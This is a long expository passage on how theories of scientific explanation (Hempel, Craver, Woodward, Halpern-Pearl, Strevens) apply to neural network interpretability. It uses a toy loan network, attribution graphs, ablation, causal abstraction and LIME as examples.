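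In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of features computes the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the rough size of the answer, and the two combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. The final 8 looks like the result of adding the 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

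A derivation of "DAG" or 95 from the parameters would be longer and more exact, but it would contain nothing about initials or last digits. The graph also shows what the model did with the words of the prompt, which an attribution to those words leaves out.

### Gaps, and parts that may not be real

By Craver's standards, the acronym graph is a good but incomplete sketch. The word "National" barely appears in the graph, although the model had to skip its initial because the N was already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing the attention patterns. The graph can't show this because it treats those patterns as fixed.

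For some prompts, this gap contains everything worth explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, "B", shows little more than a feature that responds to the right option. The model picked out 1945 through attention, so the graph doesn't show how it did this.

Error nodes leave another kind of gap. They affect later features, but nothing in the graph leads to them and nobody can say what they represent. In one example, the model refused a prompt that asked, in scrambled spelling, for a program to steal passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

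Gaps like these are common. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even their successful cases cover only a small part of what the model does. The figure of a quarter is subjective, since they judged for themselves what was satisfying.

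The graphs may also show only how the model could work, not how it does, because they describe a replacement model that may reach the same output differently. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that treats each layer separately shows a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activate one another. A cross-layer transcoder merges the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it leaves out part of the mechanism if the original model builds its representation of Copenhagen step by step.

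Experiments on the original model can partly settle this. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in it and found that the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs assigned. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over more layers. The evidence is therefore stronger for short steps in a graph than for long chains.

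The features are open to doubt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the cases, and larger transcoders gave narrower features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once and has different effects on similar inputs. This unpredictability makes it hard to count a feature as a part of the mechanism.

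These problems are less damaging to an explanation of one output than to a general theory of the model. To explain "DAG", it is enough that some features responded to "Digital" on this prompt and helped produce the token, whether or not they do the same job on other prompts.

### The same decisions by another route

Suppose that a rival bank uses a network with a single hidden unit:

$$k = \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B), \qquad \text{score} = 1 - k.$$

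It gives every applicant the same score as the first bank's network:

| Applicant has | First network (h1 − h2) | Second network (1 − k) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither income nor savings | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One of them | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Every explanation that depends only on inputs and outputs is the same for both networks, including the minimal sufficient subsets, the Shapley values and the nearest changes that would reverse a decision. But the mechanisms differ. The first network counts assets and removes any surplus. The second starts from a score of 1 and subtracts from it only if the applicant has none, so it approves people by default.

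This difference would interest an engineer who wanted to modify the network, though not most applicants. Deleting the second unit from the first bank's network changes no decisions, while deleting the only unit from the rival's network makes it approve everyone.

The second network also exposes a weakness of attribution graphs. For our applicant, its hidden unit is off, and the score of 1 comes entirely from the output's bias. A graph of only active features would contain none, even though the applicant is approved because the unit is off. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar names switch these off. To explain why the model made up an answer about someone, researchers have to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph leaves those features out.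 Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but only if they already suspect which of the millions matter.

### Many explanations of one network

Anyone who can read the two banks' parameters can tell which network is which. A more serious problem is that one fully known network can have several conflicting mechanistic explanations.

The first loan network shows how this can start. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular computation. If a circuit only has to reproduce the bank's decisions, the first hidden unit is a perfect circuit by itself, because it gives 0, 1 or 2 and the bank approves anything above 0.5. The two units together are also a perfect circuit. According to the one-unit circuit, the second unit played no part in our applicant's approval, but according to the two-unit circuit, it corrected the count.

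Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such rivals in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Removing components in every possible combination revealed 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. Interpreting each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that fitted its activations produced an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

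The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of computing "exclusive or" from simpler gates. For each gate, they looked for units whose activations could stand for its value, so that changing those activations altered the output exactly as changing the gate's value would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but even a perfect result did not establish which algorithm the network used.

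The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Nobody can count all the interpretations for a language model, and the result might be different there. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

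Researchers have also run into the problem without looking for it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two published accounts of the same model, one by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Dashiell Stander and colleagues. Each seemed sound, but they describe inconsistent mechanisms. Later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure in such networks that both had missed, and moved towards a single account. This disagreement was therefore at least partly due to unfinished research.

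### Whether there has to be one right answer

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that it doesn't matter whether an explanation is unique. If an explanation lets us predict and control what a network does, we might not care that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

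Williams and colleagues also reject the search for "the One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any of these levels as the real one, and a part at one level usually has a mechanism of its own at the level below. On this view, a large transcoder is not flawed for splitting a feature into narrower ones, and either version may be better for a given purpose.

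This is convincing when the accounts differ only in detail. "The network approves anyone with an asset" and "the network counts assets and removes the surplus" can both be true of the first bank. It is less convincing when two accounts describe the same unit as doing different things in the same calculation. Even if both predict the output, they can't both be right about how the network reached it, and an engineer who wanted to change that unit would probably change it differently depending on which account they followed.

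Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is a single true explanation inside a network. They adapt the well-known argument that it would be a miracle if a scientific theory kept making correct predictions without being roughly true. Similarly, if an account correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, it is probably close to what the network does. The argument is a good reason to trust such an account over one that predicts only the outputs, and many of Méloux and colleagues' circuits might fail such a demanding test. But if two accounts both pass, the argument gives no reason to prefer either one.

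Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between explanations by the standards that scientists use to choose between theories, including simplicity and success on new data. Simplicity helps to some extent, but Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more unit.

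Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the choice by asking only whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, and check how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's and back. If the networks share a mechanism, a network should be no more similar to its own variants than to the other network.

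In the loan example, k always equals 1 − h1 + h2, so we can calculate the second network's hidden unit from the first's. We can't calculate the first network's units from the second's, because k is 0 whether the applicant has one asset or two. This asymmetry suggests that the mechanisms differ.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted repeats. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method could save work by letting researchers study a small model in place of a large one that works the same way. But researchers must first identify which components don't matter for the task. For a large model, that depends on the circuit-finding methods whose results Méloux and colleagues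 showed to be ambiguous.

### From one token to a whole answer

An attribution graph explains the scores at one position in a text, usually for several candidate tokens. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models that take both images and text, includes enough tokens to account for at least 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the three-token example, the first two tokens account for only 91%, so the third would be included. The graph could then show what gave the third token its score, whichever token the software drew.

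Most people want an explanation of a whole answer, and the reasons for a token can lie many tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, but changing them at later positions had no effect. A graph that started at the beginning of the second line would have left out the plan. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They can't say whether the model planned nothing in the others or the transcoder lacked the right features.

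Drawing a separate graph for every token is slow. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, a powerful AI chip. At that rate, graphing a 200-token answer would take almost three days, and someone would have to read all 200 graphs.

Researchers have tried to reduce both problems. *ADAG* (2026) groups the nodes of a graph automatically and has another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, describe what each group responds to and what it promotes. Most of its tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on tasks such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into one graph per sentence. This makes long answers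 manageable, but errors can now come from the choice of tokens as well as from the tracing.

Other methods follow influence through the text instead of through features. An early word in a prompt may affect a late word in the answer only through the words between them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes one recent method that follows such routes backwards for a limited number of steps, and introduces another that adds up many routes in a single calculation. These methods can show that a conclusion depended on an earlier sentence, but not what the model did with that sentence, which is what a mechanist would want to know.

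*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warns that this gap could widen as models grow. For example, researchers can often say which features helped to produce one token in a short text, but nobody has given a complete mechanistic account of how a large model produced a long piece of reasoning.

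## Testing what would have changed the output: Woodward, Halpern and Pearl, from 2001

Craver's test for whether something is part of a mechanism involves changing it and checking whether the outcome changes. In the 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, James Woodward bases a general theory of explanation on such changes, arguing that we explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if other things had been different. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had begun developing a related definition of what it means for a fact to cause a particular event in 2001. Both theories suit neural networks, because engineers can change an input or a hidden unit, run the network again and check the output.

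### What Woodward requires of an explanation

According to Woodward, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or change its probability. An intervention sets a variable from outside and can affect the outcome only through that variable. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand intervenes on the reading but doesn't bring a storm, so the reading doesn't cause storms.

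The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) divides an explanation of this kind into a general rule, E = f(C), and the actual value of C. The rule and the value must together imply the outcome, E. The rule must also correctly describe how E would change under at least one intervention that gave C another value.

The loan network's formula, which served as a law in Hempel's deduction, meets these conditions. It gives our applicant a score of 1, and it correctly implies that removing both the income and the savings would lower the score to 0. We don't have to settle whether the formula is a law to use it in an explanation. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far we stretch it, fails once the spring breaks. It still explains the pull of a slightly stretched spring, because it correctly describes what other small stretches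 would do. Woodward calls this property invariance.

The theory also handles the counterexamples to Hempel's account. The salt would have dissolved without the hex, so the hex doesn't explain why it dissolved. If a clerk overrode the refusal, the applicant would still have no savings, so the refusal doesn't explain the lack of savings.

Some explanations that would have satisfied Hempel fail Woodward's test. "The network approves everyone with a high income, and this applicant has a high income" leaves open what happens to people without a high income. A counterfactual explanation does describe an altered case, but it gives no rule. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published photographs that image networks misclassify, including one of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a network labelled "banana". The network labelled the photograph correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "If the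 shovel had been red, the label would have been correct" is therefore true, but it makes little sense until we guess that a lot of yellow makes the network more likely to answer "banana".

Some evidence suggests that people need the rule. In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, rules and pairs of examples, for a system that advised on insulin doses. Only people who saw rules were better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor behind a piece of advice. Neither kind of explanation made people better at predicting the advice. Each rule covered only a single decision, though, so the study was a weak test of what a general rule could do.

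### Deeper explanations and more useful ones

Woodward considers an explanation deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body after a given time. We can also use Newton's law of gravitation to work out how that speed would change if the Earth were heavier or the body were much higher up. For the loan network, "anyone with income or savings scores 1, and everyone else scores 0" covers every possible file. The formula with the two hidden units is deeper because it also covers what would happen if an engineer altered a unit.

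An explanation is not deeper just because it applies to more things. The encyclopedia's example is a law that combines Galileo's law with Boyle's law about gases. The combined law covers more cases than either, but it explains no more about the pressure of a gas than Boyle's law does. Likewise, the explanation of our applicant's score would be no deeper if a hundred other banks bought the loan network.

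This standard seems to favour detail without limit. According to the encyclopedia, Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that the most detailed explanation will always answer the most questions, and so will always count as the best. Watson and Floridi give an example in *The Explanation Game*. Alice asks why an image network labelled a picture "cat", and Bob writes out the network's complete formula, with a hundred layers of a million parameters each. The formula meets all of Woodward's conditions but is useless to Alice.

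They propose a game in which Bob, who can run the network as often as he likes, fits a simpler model to its behaviour near Alice's picture. Alice asks what would happen under various changes until she can predict the answers herself. They score the explanation on how closely Bob's model matches the network, how well Alice predicts Bob's model, and how much the result helps her decide what to do. Improving one score can worsen another, so there may be no single best explanation.

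The third score is needed for cases like the following, which closely resembles the loan network. A bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It refuses a poor black applicant and tells her that her finances were the reason. This explanation is accurate and simple, but her race is an equally accurate explanation and would matter far more to her and to a regulator. Watson and Floridi conclude that an explanation has to be relevant to the person's interests as well as true. But Woodward's requirement of a general rule already helps here, because the rule "the bank approves anyone who is white or wealthy" includes both factors. The bank could hide one of them only by describing a single altered case instead of the rule.

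It also matters whether we intervene on the person or on their file. Watson and Floridi point out that a model may have no input for race and still use postcodes, which often predict it. The file then has no entry for race that we could change, so we need a larger causal model, including how race influences where people live, to find out how race affects the decisions.

### Changing units during a run

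Networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Watson and Floridi give three reasons: only the input affects the output, the same input always gives the same output, and a network quickly produces an output for any input. The 80 answers about Richard Feynman are an exception to the first two, but one that matters little for most experiments.

As the postcode example showed, a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. They recommend intervening on the activations instead.

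Ablation replaces a component's value with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. Activation patching instead uses the component's value on a carefully matched input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers run the model on "The managers" and save the value of one component. They then run it on "The manager", replacing that component's value with the saved one. If the score for "are" rises relative to the score for "is", the component affects the model's choice of verb.

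For our applicant, who has both income and savings, such experiments on the loan network give these results:

| Change during the run | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| Set h1 to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 | Refuse |
| Set h2 to zero | 2 | 0 | 2 | Approve |
| Set h1 to its average | 1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Set h2 to its average | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | Approve |
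| Copy h1 from an applicant with savings only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Copy both units from that applicant | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |

The approval depends on h1 and not on h2, but the exact score depends on both. A researcher who reports that h2 "doesn't matter" therefore has to add that this applies only to the approval.

The replacement value can also affect the result. Mueller reports that researchers generally consider zero a poor choice unless it is a component's default value, as it is for features that are active on only a few inputs. Zero is the usual value for h2, which is 0 for three-quarters of applicants, but not for h1, which is 0 for only a quarter. In this case, zero and the average lead to the same decisions. They wouldn't if the bank approved every score above −0.5, because setting h1 to zero would then lead to a refusal and setting it to its average would lead to an approval.

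The last two rows are stranger. Both applicants got the loan, yet copying h1 from one run to the other leads to a refusal.

### Which facts caused this approval

We can use Woodward's rule to predict what the network would do with any file, but not to settle whether our applicant's income caused the approval. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about what caused a particular event, which philosophers call actual causation.

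Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which a fact caused an event if the event would not have happened without that fact. Our applicant's income and savings both fail this test, because removing either one alone leaves the score at 1.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a forest fire with the same structure. Two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned down the whole forest. Halpern and Pearl apply the "but for" test after changing something else about the case. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first one's match, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause by the same reasoning.

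Without limits, this idea would let in too many causes. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have depended on Billy's throw, but Billy's throw didn't break it. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a second condition. Write [X ← x] for an intervention that sets X to x. The fact that X = x caused an outcome φ if:

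1. X = x is true and φ happened.
2. We can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a value x′ for X and values w′ for W such that
   - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] makes φ false;
   - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] leaves φ true for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary. (X can be several facts taken together.)

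Condition 2(a) is the "but for" test under changed circumstances. Condition 2(b) requires that the changed circumstances not create a new route to the outcome. Billy's throw fails condition 2(b) because if Suzy doesn't throw and we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

In the loan example, X is income and W is savings. With savings set to 0, the bank approves the applicant with income and refuses the applicant without it, so income is a cause. Savings are also a cause. This version of the definition dates from 2005.

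Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. When we test X, we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not give them new ones, and condition 2(b) then follows. We can no longer remove the savings while testing the income, so if we consider only the file and the decision, neither fact is a cause by itself. The two facts together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The result changes if we include the hidden units. We can now hold h2 at its actual value of 1 and set income to 0, which reduces h1 to 1 and the score to 0. The bank refuses the loan, so income counts as a cause by itself, and so do savings. This doesn't work at the rival bank, whose network subtracts a single unit k from 1, because holding k at its actual value of 0 gives a score of 1 whatever the file contains.

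| Test | First bank | Rival bank |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| 2005 definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| 2015 definition, file and decision only | The two together | The two together |
| 2015 definition, with hidden units | Each is a cause | The two together |

Halpern considers a similar result for the forest fire and calls it "a feature of the modified definition, not a bug". If we include the mechanism among the variables, we presumably care which mechanism produced the outcome, and that mechanism would have been different without the lightning or the match. This is reasonable for a fire investigator, but less attractive for two loan applicants with identical files, whose banks would have to give them different reasons because of arithmetic that neither can see.

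Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on which variables we include. They think people who disagree about causes are often really disagreeing about how best to describe the situation. For most events, people may also disagree about which equations are true. If we can read a network's parameters, we know the equations, so we only have to choose which variables to include.

### When another part takes over

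In large models, removing a component sometimes changes the output less than expected because other components make up for it. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". When they disabled the attention heads that copied the name, other heads took over. (An attention head is one of several parts of an attention layer that work side by side.)

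McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was how much the layer's own output added directly to the winning token's score. The other was how much that score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts:

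$$\Delta_{\text{ablate}} = \bigl[\hat{\pi}(x \mid \text{do}(A = \tilde{a})) - \hat{\pi}(x)\bigr]_i$$

Here x is the prompt, A is the layer's output, ã is the replacement, and π̂ is the list of token scores with their average subtracted. The index i refers to the winning token, and "do" marks an intervention.

They expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it had the smaller effect. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the winning score, also lowered it less. On average, later layers compensated for only part of what ablation removed.

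Engineers sometimes train networks with dropout, which switches off random parts during training and would favor the development of backups. This model was trained without dropout, so it is not clear why it compensates.

To see the problem for explanation, suppose a third bank's network has a main unit m, which is 1 for anyone with income or savings, and a backup unit b = ReLU(A + B − 2m). The score is m + b. For our applicant, m is 1, b is 0 and the score is 1. If we set m to 0, b rises to 2 and the bank still approves. We might conclude that m had nothing to do with the approval, even though it supplied the whole original score.

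This case has the same structure as Suzy and Billy, and Halpern's 2015 definition handles it well. If we hold b at its actual value of 0 while setting m to 0, the score falls to 0, so m caused the approval. McGrath and colleagues' direct measure is similar because it leaves out later adjustments. It is therefore a better guide than ablation to what a layer contributed on the actual run, although it misses whatever the layer contributed through other layers. An engineer who plans to delete the layer needs the ablation result instead, because the backup will still be there afterwards.

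Mueller argues that "but for" tests systematically miss causes when several are each enough to produce the effect. We could look for such causes by ablating components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss three components that each back up the other two.

Mueller's second warning is that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of steps. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the loan network, h1 depends on the income and the approval depends on h1, but removing the income doesn't change the approval, because h2 falls as well.

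Researchers who keep only the components that affect the output may therefore leave out steps they need. Earlier work had studied how Pythia 70M, a small model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with "4". The resulting circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but didn't show how the model computed it. Mueller traced that feature instead of the final token. The new diagram ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for rising sequences. But it also included features for numbers in citations, which probably reflected the test data more than the way the model counts. Keeping every such step would make a diagram too large to read.

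### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers sometimes start with an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for this in 2021, based on causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the matched part's activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. If this holds for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The share of pairs that pass is a common measure of how well the algorithm matches the network.

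Suppose we think the loan network counts the applicant's assets and approves anyone with at least one. If we match the count to h1 alone, the swap usually works. It fails when the first applicant has two assets and the second has one. The algorithm then predicts an approval, but h1 becomes 1 while h2 stays at 1, and the network refuses. This happens for one pair in eight, so the match is 87.5% accurate. If we match the count to h1 and h2 together, every swap works.

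This test is demanding because the network has to respond correctly to changes inside it as well as to new inputs. But the match can be complicated. Mueller notes that researchers may look for it among combinations of many units, and may train it automatically. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, we can match any algorithm to any network if the match can be as complicated as we like. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for the same task, working out who receives the drink, to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

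The untrained loan network described earlier shows roughly why. Its first unit had a different total for each of the eight files, so a lookup table could translate those totals into the number of assets, or into anything else we might calculate from the file. The table would do the counting, using the network's totals only to tell the files apart.

One remedy is to allow only simple matches, such as weighted sums of units. Any success is then more impressive, but we have to assume that the network represents its variables in that simple way. If it doesn't, we could miss the algorithm it uses. Even simple matches can fit more than one algorithm. For example, the rival bank's variable k always equals 1 − h1 + h2, which is 1 minus the score, so we can find it in the first bank's network with a weighted sum.

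### Stating what an experiment measures

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want interpretability researchers to be more explicit about what their experiments can establish. They ask researchers to name the estimand (the exact quantity they are trying to measure) and the kinds of intervention they have in mind. They also ask them to state which rival hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart, and which assumptions they rely on to rule out others. The statistical approach of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is similar, but Joshi and colleagues base theirs on Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of causal question.

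Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
- Does changing those activations make the model refuse more or less often?
- On one particular prompt, where the model wrongly complied, which change would have made it refuse?

Evidence that answers one question doesn't necessarily answer the next. A successful probe answers the first, but people often report it as if it answered the second. The distinction between the second and third matters most for explaining a single output. In the loan example, the bank would approve 100% of applicants if they all had a high income and 50% if none did. Income therefore has an average effect of 50 percentage points, but removing our applicant's income has no effect on the decision.

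A forward pass is repeatable, so researchers can test the effect of a specific change to the activations on one run by running the same prompt again with that change. If the software draws tokens at random, they also have to reuse the random numbers. Joshi and colleagues think that answers to the third kind of question are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for changes this specific. Verification is harder when someone describes the change in ordinary language, such as "if the model had recognised the request as harmful", because researchers must first know which activations represent recognising harm.

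Naming the rival hypotheses is useful too. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which nobody can do by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, nobody can tell the two banks' networks apart just by sending them files, since the banks' decisions always agree, but setting the hidden units to zero distinguishes the networks immediately.

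### Combinations that never occur

In the loan network, h1 can be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can be 0 or 1, which makes six combinations. Only three ever occur, namely (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Changing either unit alone during our applicant's run always produces one of the other three or, when the new value is an average, some other combination that no file could produce. That is why copying h1 from one approved applicant to another led to a refusal. We might doubt whether we can learn anything about the actual run from such an experiment.

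These experiments can be defended, because interventions are usually meant to break a connection that normally holds. Biologists delete a gene to find out what it does, even when every healthy animal has it. Because h1 and h2 always change together in a fixed pattern, we can't separate their effects by trying more files. Setting h1 to 0 correctly shows that the score rises and falls with h1 if h2 stays the same, and this was as true on our applicant's run as on any other.

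An unusual combination of values may activate units that played no part in the run. Suppose training had left the loan network with a third unit, h3 = ReLU(h2 − h1), and the network added five times its value to the score. No real applicant has an h2 larger than h1, so h3 is always 0 for them and every score is the same as before. But if we set our applicant's h1 to 0, h3 becomes 1 and the score is 0 − 1 + 5 = 4. The bank still approves, and we wrongly conclude that the approval didn't depend on h1. A large network could contain many such units, and nobody would have had reason to notice them.

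Holding h3 at its actual value of 0 solves the problem here, as holding b at 0 did for the backup. But holding a value fixed can also produce impossible combinations. For the applicant with a high income and no savings, adding savings while holding h1 at its actual value leads to a refusal. Halpern's 2015 definition therefore counts the lack of savings as a cause of the approval, which is the same mistake Lewis's theory makes.

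Drawing on joint work with Christopher Hitchcock, Halpern suggests avoiding such results by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as a train taking the right-hand track when the switch points left. In the loan network, we could ignore any combination of file entries and unit values that never occurs. The lack of savings is then no longer a cause. But our first applicant's income is no longer a cause by itself under the 2015 definition either, because that result also relied on both units being 1.

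The 2005 definition does better with this restriction. It lets us set savings and h2 to 0 while testing income, and removing the income then gives exactly the values of an applicant who has nothing. Income and savings each count as a cause of our first applicant's approval, and a lack of savings never counts as a cause of any applicant's approval.

Most applicants would probably want this answer, but it is the same for both banks, because the restriction leaves only situations that real files could produce. We can't learn from it how either network reached its decision. To learn that, researchers have to try combinations that never occur, and then check whether the result came from units that were idle on the actual run.

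## Simplified accounts, and whether an explanation must be true: from 2008

Experiments on a network produce far more facts about a run than an explanation needs. In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens offered a procedure for deciding which facts to leave out. We start with a true account of an event's causes that implies the event occurred. We then delete details, or make them vaguer, as long as the account still implies this. Whatever remains made a difference to whether the event occurred. For example, if a ball broke a window, we can delete the moon's pull on the ball and replace the ball's exact speed with a range of speeds that would all have broken the glass.

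### Leaving out and misdescribing

For our applicant with income, savings and a prosperous postcode, we can delete the postcode and then either the income or the savings, but not both. This gives the same two short explanations as the minimal sufficient subsets. Making the details vaguer works better, because "income plus savings is at least 1" still implies the approval and we don't have to choose between the two explanations. Strevens doesn't let us join unrelated causes with "or", since we could then explain a death by "poison or a fall". But the loan network first adds income and savings together, so he would probably allow this description.

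Everything in such an explanation is true, but scientists also explain things using assumptions they know to be false, called idealisations. A common derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide. They collide constantly, but Strevens argues that the collisions make no difference to the law and that the false assumption serves to indicate this. Similarly, we could explain our applicant's approval while pretending that everyone lives in the same district, but not while pretending that savings lower the score, because savings affect decisions.

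Other philosophers give falsehoods a larger role. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a false model can give us understanding if it is close enough to the truth for our purposes. Henk de Regt requires a theory to be consistent, fit the evidence and be intelligible, but not to be true. According to Erasmus and colleagues, he considers a theory intelligible if scientists can foresee its typical consequences without exact calculation. Standards of intelligibility change. Páez quotes de Regt's example that people in the seventeenth century found only contact forces intelligible, but after Newton's success, action at a distance became the model to follow.

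Some critics reply that the false parts of an idealisation only make it convenient, and that any understanding comes from the true parts. This seems right for the gas, where we learn that collisions don't matter. If so, a simplified account of a network can be good despite its false parts, as long as they don't concern anything that affected the output.

### A straight line around one input

Many methods explain a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs and reading that instead. The simpler model is called a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single input. It looks for

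$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where f is the network, x is the input and G is a family of simple models, usually weighted sums of a few features. To create the altered inputs z, the software switches off random parts of x, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image. It runs the network on each one and chooses the g that best matches the results. The weight π<sub>x</sub>(z) is smaller for altered inputs that are further from x, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models.

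An approximate account can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned a quirk of the data that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

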